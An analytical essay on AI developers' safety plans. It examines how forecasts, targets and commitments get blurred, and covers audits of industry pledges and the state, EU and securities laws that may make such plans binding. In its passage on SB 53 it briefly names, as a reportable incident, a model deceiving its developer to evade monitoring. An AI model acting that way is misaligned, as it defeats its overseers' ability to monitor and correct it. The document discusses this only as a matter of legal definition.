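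These readings give very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year when it made the pledge, and its capacity then tripled annually. A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over the four years, is 20 units. A fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years is 80 units. A fifth of its total capacity over the four years, including growth, is 800 units.

Spread over four years: 4 × 5 = 20

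Same amount every year: 4 × 20 = 80

Share of growing capacity: 0.2 × (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700) = 800

The words "to date" rule out the largest figure, but people easily forgot them. Even Fortune's headline left them out, referring to "20% of its computing power". If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI fell far short of the pledge as most people understood it. Only the company's internal records could show whether it met the smallest figure. A pledge of resources, which Williams and Freund recommend for Anthropic's roadmap, needs to include a formula for calculating the amount as well as a percentage.

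The four-year target formally runs until July 2027. Missing it would be little evidence of dishonesty, since OpenAI warned that it might fail. The computing pledge deserves a harsher judgement. But OpenAI announced the two together, so people tend either to remember them as a single promise to solve alignment or to excuse both because of that warning.

### Accident or advantage

Much of this confusion is probably unintentional, since several people write a safety plan and others revise it, often in a hurry. In Anthropic's roadmap, the forecast at the bottom of the page still lists the retired Constitution work among the goals and uses the inference project's old name. A section on "today's" safeguards is dated February. Anthropic gains nothing from these leftovers, which make the company look careless.

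Legal caution may explain some of the weaker verbs, such as "aim". thezvi asked whether Anthropic calls its roadmap items goals so that it can't violate state laws on safety frameworks. But that motive doesn't explain the "We will" in the policy or the footnote about commitments, since a lawyer trying to limit what Anthropic could be held to would have deleted both. The mixture of wording looks more like the work of several people with different purposes than of one cautious editor.

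Uncertainty is a weaker excuse. Developers don't know what their models will be able to do next year or which safeguards will work, but that is a reason to write "we expect" or "we aim" about results. Anthropic does this in its passage on biological and chemical misuse while still promising what it controls. Uncertainty about the future also doesn't explain why a company hasn't specified which of its present statements are promises.

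Critics can answer that the ambiguity benefits developers whatever its cause. A company gets credit for a promise when it publishes the sentence, and can choose a weaker reading when the promise is due. Companies' clarifications are some evidence for this.

| Unclear wording | How the developer resolved it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How often Anthropic had to test its models (2024) | Clarified the interval and extended it from three months to six | More time |
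| What "doubling" AI progress meant in Anthropic's threshold (2026) | Chose the rate of progress over researchers' productivity | A threshold that is harder to reach |
| When Anthropic's 90 days for publishing its Constitution began (2026) | Counted from deployment instead of from internal changes | A later deadline |
| Whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards required long-range autonomy (2026) | Said that they did | Fewer safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |

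All four cases went in the developer's favor. But the sample is small and not random, and there were respectable reasons for the changes. Anthropic also reported its own cases. In 2024 it disclosed its late tests and another ambiguity, about whether it should have updated its policy before changing some of its tests. It wrote that it would try to clarify such wording proactively in future. A company exploiting vague language would have had little reason to volunteer any of this.

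But ambiguity can favour a developer even if nobody planned it. Staff have most reason to notice an unclear sentence when the strict reading is about to delay a release or put the company in breach, and by then the company has an interest in the answer. By its own account, OpenAI noticed the ambiguity in its framework shortly before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A strict reading at that point would have been against the company's interests. Outsiders can catch some of these sentences early. Readers spotted the problem with "doubling" soon after Anthropic published it and before any model had reached the threshold.

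The stronger complaint is that companies leave ambiguous sentences uncorrected. In a review of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thezvi objected that neither the goals nor the commitments seemed binding, and wrote, "We need new words for things." Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, partly to clarify its wording, but the table still introduces the monitoring with "We will" under a footnote about commitments. The mistake does Anthropic little harm, so the company has had little reason to correct it, which explains the wording without assuming deception.

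## What the confusion does to accountability

Developers lose little by leaving an ambiguous sentence in a safety plan, but people who want to hold them to account may lose a good deal. The argument for thinking so has four steps:

1. People can hold a developer to account only if they know what standard it had to meet, know what it did, and can attach some consequence to a failure.
2. If they can't tell whether a statement was a forecast, a target or a commitment, they don't know the standard.
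3. The developer can therefore wait until it has failed, and then pick the kind of statement that makes the failure look least serious.
4. So nobody can hold it to account for that statement.

Step 1 is slightly too strict. Drivers owe other people reasonable care, though nobody has listed in advance everything this requires. The standard still works because a court independent of the driver decides what it meant in each case. But AI developers mostly interpret their own plans, so readers need to know the standard beforehand.

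Readers also need to know what the developer did, and better wording wouldn't give them that information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers partly because it "often remains unclear" whether companies follow their own frameworks.

Step 2 is true of only some failures. Suppose a company wrote "We will have automated misuse detection by 1 January" and then assigned nobody to build it. The company behaved badly whether the statement was an insincere forecast, a sham target or a broken commitment. The kind of statement matters if the company instead worked hard and finished in March. Step 2 also doesn't account for statements whose kind is clear but whose content is vague. "We commit to protecting children" is plainly a commitment, but people could disagree about whether a company had kept it.

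Clear examples of step 3 are harder to find than the critics' complaints suggest. Gallagher sorts recent disputes by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. The companies argued that a rule didn't cover the model in question, or they rewrote the rule, but none of them said that a commitment had only ever been a target.

A text can let a company decide later whether a promise binds it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this "a strong pre-commitment". But the signatories also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if they publish their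 reasons. The promise is in paragraph IV, so a company that abandoned it could say it had only updated its approach.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. All four companies, or their parent companies, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Whether they broke those commitments or used their right to revise them depends on which sentence of the text a reader thinks takes precedence.

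The conclusion in step 4 is therefore too strong. Critics can still embarrass a developer over an unclear statement, but they first have to win an argument about what it meant, and the developer can prolong that argument until most people lose interest.

### Who bears the cost

When a developer passes off a broken commitment as a missed target, the people who received the commitment get an explanation of the delay, although the developer owed them what was promised, even if late, or a remedy.

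The opposite mistake hurts honest forecasters. Suppose a company gains 2 points of reputation by publishing its forecast of when a safeguard will be ready. If it turns out to be late, it loses 10 points, because newspapers report a broken promise. Publishing pays only if the company is more than 80 per cent sure of the date:

10 × (1 − p) < 2, so p > 0.8

A company that is 70 per cent sure of finishing by January will either say nothing or publish an April date that it is surer of, so readers never see its honest estimate. If readers treated a miss as an ordinary forecasting error and deducted only 3 points, the expected loss would be 0.9 points and the company would do better to publish the January date.

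People act on what they think a company has promised. Some of Anthropic's staff took their jobs partly because of its pledge to pause, and that choice is hard to reverse. Customers choose products based on safety claims. Lawmakers may delay a rule because companies already seem to have bound themselves. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

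Nobody has shown that a legislature dropped a rule because it mistook a target for a commitment. In Britain, Peter Kyle said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. After he became the responsible minister, the government delayed its plans for regulation. TIME attributed the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration, so the companies' pledges may have had little influence on it.

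Distrust can also spread from one statement to others. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Williams and Freund noted that some people had lost trust in its commitments generally. How far distrust should spread depends on what failed. Suppose half of all developers are reliable, keeping 95 per cent of their commitments and meeting 70 per cent of their targets, while the other half keep 60 per cent and meet 50 per cent. An outsider who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that it is reliable at about 11 per cent after seeing it break one commitment, but at about 38 per cent after seeing it miss one target.

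| What the outsider knows | Chance that the developer is reliable |
|---|---|
| It broke a commitment | 5 ÷ (5 + 40) = 11% |
| It missed a target | 30 ÷ (30 + 50) = 38% |
| It failed at something that could equally have been either | 17.5 ÷ (17.5 + 45) = 28% |

The confusion raises the company that broke a commitment from 11 per cent to 28, and lowers the one that only missed a target from 38 per cent to 28. These figures are invented, but whenever a broken commitment is worse evidence about a company than a missed target, hiding the difference helps the company that broke its commitment at the other's expense. A company that keeps its commitments therefore has a selfish reason to label its statements as forecasts, targets or commitments.

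### What the audits measured

Several groups have checked whether companies kept their pledges. Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

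A zero in this audit means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a breach. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even if a company also did things that worked against the same goal.

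Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds. Two people who each said yes at random 53 per cent of the time would agree on about half:

0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50

Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Phrases such as "advancing privacy" don't specify how much advancing is enough. Labelling each statement as a forecast, target or commitment wouldn't have helped much, because everyone involved already knew that these were commitments.

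The Seoul signatories made one promise that was far easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) reported that month that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept this promise. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. The grades also reflect its view of the frameworks' quality, so they don't measure only whether the signatories kept the promise.

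In November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Going by the twelve policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some could reply that they build no frontier models, since the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That is a reasonable excuse for not testing a model, but a weaker one for not publishing a document they had specifically agreed to publish.

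*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to, scoring each against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so applying older industries' standards to a young one doesn't fully explain the low scores.

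Stelling and colleagues' audit covered what companies wrote, not what they did. No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. They add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat.

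The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is the broadest of these audits. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, including test results, whistleblowing policies and companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C-plus overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only the averages. Conduct under the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators in the section on sharing information, so a company could break those commitments with very little effect on its grade.

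| Auditor | What it examined | Result | Did it separate forecasts, targets and commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of what 16 companies did | Average of 53% | No. It scored open-ended aims as commitments |
| The Midas Project | Frameworks that 16 companies owed by February 2025 | Ten fell short | It had no need to for the deadline, which was a commitment |
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of 12 frameworks | Median of 18% | No, though it criticised discretionary wording |
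| Future of Life Institute | Policies and conduct at nine companies | C-plus to F | No |

Readers can't calculate from these audits what share of their commitments developers have kept. An auditor would first have to list the commitments, leaving out forecasts and targets, and none of the four did this for a company's whole safety plan.

### Late documents from xAI and Google DeepMind

Journalists have sometimes complained about the wrong missed date. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." By the ordinary meaning of "plan", this was a target. When 10 May passed with no new version, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that xAI had missed a "self-imposed deadline". That is accurate, but "promised" in the headline makes the target sound like a commitment.

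xAI had broken a commitment three months earlier. As a signatory at Seoul, it had agreed to publish a framework with thresholds by the Paris summit. Its draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and where the thresholds should have been, xAI had put "X%" with an example in brackets. The missed target in May drew attention to the document, but the Seoul commitment gave people better grounds to complain about it.

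When xAI (2025) published a fuller version on 20 August, the commitment was about six months overdue and the target more than three. Careful readers disagreed about what the new version contained. Gallagher describes a clear limit on how often a model may lie, while the critical review *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that the draft had thresholds for test results and the new version had none. xAI probably added to the confusion by introducing its thresholds as ones that it "may utilize".

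The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned when its safety documentation was due, a date nobody had set. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and within days had offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release, and detailed safety results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. In early April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had reneged on its commitments, including one made at the White House. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making a similar charge about Google's Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

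Google can argue that it met the literal terms of the Seoul commitment, because signatories agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities" without setting a deadline, and Google did report them. But a company that tells governments it will publish safety information knows that they expect it in time to be useful, and under Scanlon's account of promising, the obligation comes from knowingly creating that assurance. Google said at the time that the release was "experimental", but that explanation is hard to accept for a product that anybody could use.

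The parliamentarians had a narrower complaint about outside testing. The signatories had agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google didn't initially answer when a journalist asked whether it had given the model to governments for testing. It later told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model, but only after the public release. Google gave this explanation late, but again the text set no deadline. Google also hadn't promised to have the institute's results before release, since the signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

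A definition has helped OpenAI too. Nolan notes that it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that the model was "not a frontier model". The parliamentarians seem to have understood the problem, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access and to publish its reports on a set timetable. If Google agreed to both, it would be clear whether a late report was a breach.

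### Central banks and corporate climate targets

Economists have studied the difference between forecasts and promises because central banks can get opposite results from the two. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls a central bank's guidance "Delphic" if the bank only forecasts the economy and its own likely policy, and "Odyssean" if the bank commits itself to a future action.

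In August 2011, for example, the US Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates at least until mid-2013. The Fed wanted people to spend more, and the announcement gave them a reason to if they took it as a promise that borrowing would stay cheap even if the economy recovered early. But anyone who took it as a forecast learned that the Fed expected two more weak years, which is a reason to spend less.

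Campbell and colleagues found that the Fed's guidance moved financial markets, as credible guidance should. But private forecasters didn't respond as they would have to a pure promise to keep interest rates low. When the Fed signalled lower rates than they had expected, they tended to raise their unemployment forecasts, as if it had revealed bad news about the economy. An audience given an unclear statement will choose an interpretation, which may work against the speaker.

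Something similar could happen with a safety plan. If a developer writes that it will have strong safeguards by the time its models can automate research, a government may relax if it reads this as a forecast, or ask to inspect the work if it reads it as a commitment. The analogy is limited because few people can see a developer's safeguards, whereas everyone can see what interest rate a central bank sets, and investors who misread the bank lose money and learn.

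Corporate climate targets are a better guide to what happens when a clearly stated goal is missed. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 targets disappeared from the companies' reporting. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant stock market reaction or change in the companies' environmental ratings. Yet companies had received better ratings and more favorable coverage when they announced their targets.

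In a way, the 320 did worse than the 88 because they never reported the outcomes of their targets. They had little reason to report them, since they got nearly all the credit when they announced the targets.

Clear wording may not produce accountability by itself. The climate targets had a figure and a year, yet companies that missed them faced almost no consequences. AI developers get much closer attention than most of those companies, but the attention is uneven. When the parliamentarians wrote to Google, xAI had already released Grok 4 without any safety report. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, the group behind the letter, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby. Google's DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

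### The case against strict commitments

Holden Karnofsky's strongest objection to strict commitments, drawn from Anthropic's old policy, is that they distort a company's judgement of risk. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky also felt pressure to find that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

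Williams and Freund point to a related problem with escape clauses. If a company may go ahead when it would add little to the danger its rivals already pose, it has an incentive to argue that it adds little, even when it adds a lot.

The evidence for this distortion is mostly the testimony of one insider, Karnofsky, who was arguing for the change it supports. But a company gains nothing by admitting that its risk assessments were under strain, and the mechanism is plausible. Suppose the staff think it 60 per cent likely that a model has crossed a threshold. They can comfortably report this if it only means switching on some filters, but if it means halting the company for a year, they will look hard for reasons to lower the estimate to 40 per cent.

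The pressure comes partly from the strict commitment and partly from the company judging its own model. Outside evaluators with no stake in the release could report 60 per cent whatever the consequences for the developer. Unclear wording doesn't remove the pressure; in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it was on the meaning of a sentence rather than the result of a test.

Strict commitments can also encourage people to satisfy only the wording. Karnofsky expects this whenever the staff responsible for a safeguard think it is unreasonable. Numerical commitments are especially easy to satisfy this way, as xAI may have shown with its limit on lying. Companies can do the same with vague commitments, as Meta's point for protecting children suggests. The objection therefore applies to any badly chosen commitment, whether strict or vague.

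A strict commitment may also require a company to do the wrong thing. If Google had promised full safety results on the day of every release, its testers might have rushed, or neglected a more urgent danger to finish a document. A promise to publish within a month would have given them time but left the first users uninformed. Nobody can be sure in advance which rule is better. Karnofsky adds that if people treat every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit their mistakes.

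He prefers to rely on companies explaining themselves. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update. This made them reluctant to weaken the safeguards but did not forbid it. It is a good argument for reporting, but staff will only be reluctant if they believe there will be a next update, so the company must at least commit to publishing one.

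These are all reasons for a company to promise less, but not to be unclear about which of its statements are promises. A company that fears committing to the wrong act can publish a target and call it one. Williams and Freund came to a similar view of Anthropic's rewrite after first reacting negatively. They think it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

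One defence of ambiguity is that sixteen companies might never have signed a precise text at Seoul, and agreements often need vague wording. But the most precise commitment they signed was to publish a document by a set date, and by December 2025 ten of the original sixteen had published one, some of them late. It is harder to tell what the vaguer paragraphs achieved.

Another defence of the confusion is that staff may work harder towards a goal if they half believe that it binds the company. That could be true until they find out that it doesn't, and some of them will then discount the company's real commitments as well. Anthropic didn't need the confusion in at least one case, when it finished its automated red-teaming system early under a goal that it had openly called non-binding.

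Promising less has a drawback, even when a company is clear about it. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of the pledge would have attracted heavy scrutiny, and perhaps the attention of regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if the company publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports.

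Clear labels would make such a retreat easier to see but wouldn't prevent it, since a company could honestly label everything in its safety plan a target. Gallagher recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. If they are right, developers that label their statements honestly will have few costly commitments to label, and asking developers for such commitments won't be enough to get them.

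## When law makes a published safety plan binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of the same text. None of the three states limits how much risk a model may pose. Each developer writes its own rules and the state can penalise it for ignoring them, so whether a plan says "we will" or "we aim to" can determine whether the state has anything to enforce.

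### Three similar statutes

The Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places the main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework has to cover only models above that computing threshold, so a company could leave out a very capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

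The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from models used only inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count unless it hurt someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or involved that kind of deception.

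New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with a close copy of California's. It requires slightly more, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects. It also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

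Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires an annual independent audit. The Act delays both the framework and the audits until 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
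|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for publishing a material change, with reasons | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
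| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Which sentences a state can enforce

All three statutes require a developer to "comply with" its framework. Suppose a framework says "We will have automated misuse detection by 1 January" and the developer finishes in March. If that sentence is a commitment, the developer has failed to comply. If the framework had said "We aim to", the developer could argue that it complied by trying, and the attorney general would probably have to show that the developer made no serious effort. If the framework had said "We expect to", there would be nothing to comply with, because a prediction doesn't require anybody to act.

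The statutory definition of a framework supports this reading. It refers to "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol is a rule about what to do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said developers would become accountable "for the commitments made in their frameworks". But the statutes don't mention forecasts, targets or commitments, so a court would have to interpret an ambiguous "will". That is still better for outsiders than what happened in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI interpreted its own table.

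A separate rule can make a forecast or target unlawful. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This is close to the ordinary standard for an honest forecast. A company that wrote "We expect strong safeguards by June" and finished in December would not be liable if it had believed the date and had decent evidence for it. It could be liable if its engineers had already told managers that June was impossible. A target works similarly, because publishing one implies that the company is still pursuing it.

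| Wording in the framework | When it might breach the duty to comply | When it might be a false or misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not release the model until the safeguards work" | The company releases it earlier | The company never meant to wait |
| "We aim to finish the safeguards by June" | The company makes no real effort | The company has already given up |
| "We expect to finish the safeguards by June" | Never, on the ordinary meaning of "comply" | The company doesn't believe it, or has no reasonable basis for it |

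The rule on false statements also covers statements outside the framework. It could apply to a blog post, an interview or Anthropic's roadmap, provided the statement is material and concerns catastrophic risk. A company that moves a sentence out of its legal framework may no longer have to comply with it, but the sentence is still subject to the rule on false statements.

A developer can also change a commitment before it has to keep it. All three statutes require it to publish a material modification and a justification "within 30 days", but none requires advance notice. On a literal reading, a company could drop a safeguard on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The attorney general could answer that the company must comply with the version on its website until it replaces it. That seems the better reading, since the same sentence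 of each statute requires companies to publish the framework and follow it. Even so, a company could publish the new version minutes before the release. The law therefore requires a developer to keep its commitment or openly revise it, but does not require enough warning for outsiders to object.

### Attorneys general, employees and auditors

The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. Fines could add up if a court counted each model or each day as a separate violation, but the statutes don't specify how to count. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which also lists the good-faith exception among the later changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a similar tenfold cut in New York,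 where the original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

An official finding of a violation could damage a company more than the fine, because customers, investors and other regulators would no longer have to decide whether a watchdog's reading of the framework was better than the company's.

Residents can't collect these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out any private right to sue under their acts. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, but the act has no general exclusion of private suits. A plaintiff there might try using the state's unfair competition law, which sometimes lets private parties seek a court order against conduct that is unlawful under another statute.

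Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are often the only people who know whether a team was really trying to meet a target. In California and Illinois, they may tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe their company has broken the state's act, and the company may not retaliate. California also lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case.

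In Illinois, auditors will routinely have to answer some of these questions. They must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and its rationale, and assess the company's internal controls. To do that, they will need to decide which sentences in the framework are rules. They will see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

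The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again could still read an unclear "will" as a target rather than a commitment. The attorney general can obtain the report on request, which should discourage the most generous readings, but the developer is allowed to redact that copy too.

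Federal law could override many of these state requirements. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that federal efforts to limit state AI laws could affect both the New York and California acts. Illinois passed its law despite opposition from the Trump administration.

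### The forecast that Europe asks for

The American statutes regulate only misleading forecasts, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to make forecasts. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to define tiers of risk and to estimate when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

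Under the code, companies include uncertainty in their forecasts, which is much better than writing "as soon as early 2027". A company that gives a 30 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within a year has done what it agreed to do, whether or not a model gets there. It would fall short if it gave no estimate, or gave one without reasons. METR (2025) provides an example framework, based mainly on the code, with a section for these timelines, so a company doesn't have to invent a format.

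Other parts of the code concern conduct. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises one measure as a promise to base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using models on whether the company deems their systemic risks acceptable. The measure is worded as a commitment, but the company makes the judgement that triggers it, just as it judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

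Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it in another way. The European Commission can't fine a signatory for breaking the code itself, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest defence against a charge of breaking the Act.

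The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them on these providers from August 2026. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian penalty for one violation.

The public may never see the forecasts. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but must publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its European safety framework. A regulator could therefore track the accuracy of a developer's forecasts while customers and journalists saw only phrases such as "the near future".

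### Investors and forward-looking statements

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its investors, unlike the residents of New York, can sue if they lose money because the company misled them about its safety work.

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies some protection from private suits over "forward-looking statements". A company can defeat such a suit if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors fail to prove that it actually knew the statement was false. The Act's definition includes projections and "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", so it covers both forecasts and targets.

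The warning has to be specific to be meaningful. A company could write, "We aim to finish the monitoring system by July, but we may move its engineers to more urgent security work," which describes a real risk, whereas "Actual results may differ" gives investors very little information. The protection also doesn't cover statements about the present, so a warning about the future won't help a company that writes that its monitoring is already running when it isn't.

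This safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company also files a registration statement before it sells shares in an offering, and investors who buy those shares can sue it over a material falsehood in that document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Companies still put warnings in these documents because courts may find that a forecast wasn't misleading when read with its warnings.

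In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how this stricter rule applies to opinions. A sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. On that reasoning, a newly listed developer could lawfully write "We believe our safeguards will be sufficient" and be mistaken, but its legal position would be weaker if it omitted that its own testers disagreed.

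Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, matters for its safety policies mostly because of how it divides control of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors and that public shareholders have almost no control. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shareholders who want stricter or looser safeguards can't vote in directors to adopt them. They can sell their shares, or sue if the company described its policies misleadingly.

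Investors may find it hard to sue over a broken safety policy. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's ethics code. The court considered the code aspirational and found that publishing it didn't amount to a claim that everyone followed it. A developer could make the same argument about a safety plan, although a precise statement such as "We have never released a model without this test" would be harder to describe as an aspiration.

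Securities law can improve or worsen the wording of safety plans. It gives companies a reason to label forecasts and explain what could make them fail. But a promise not to release a model also concerns the future, so a cautious lawyer may attach the same disclaimer to it. Readers would then see one warning covering forecasts, targets and commitments.

Securities law also protects different people from those who would suffer most in a disaster. Investors who sue under it can recover for little other than a fall in the value of their shares, which SB 53 expressly excludes from its definition of damage.

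### Voluntary dates and unwelcome warnings

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and in December the White House set deadlines for some of them. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

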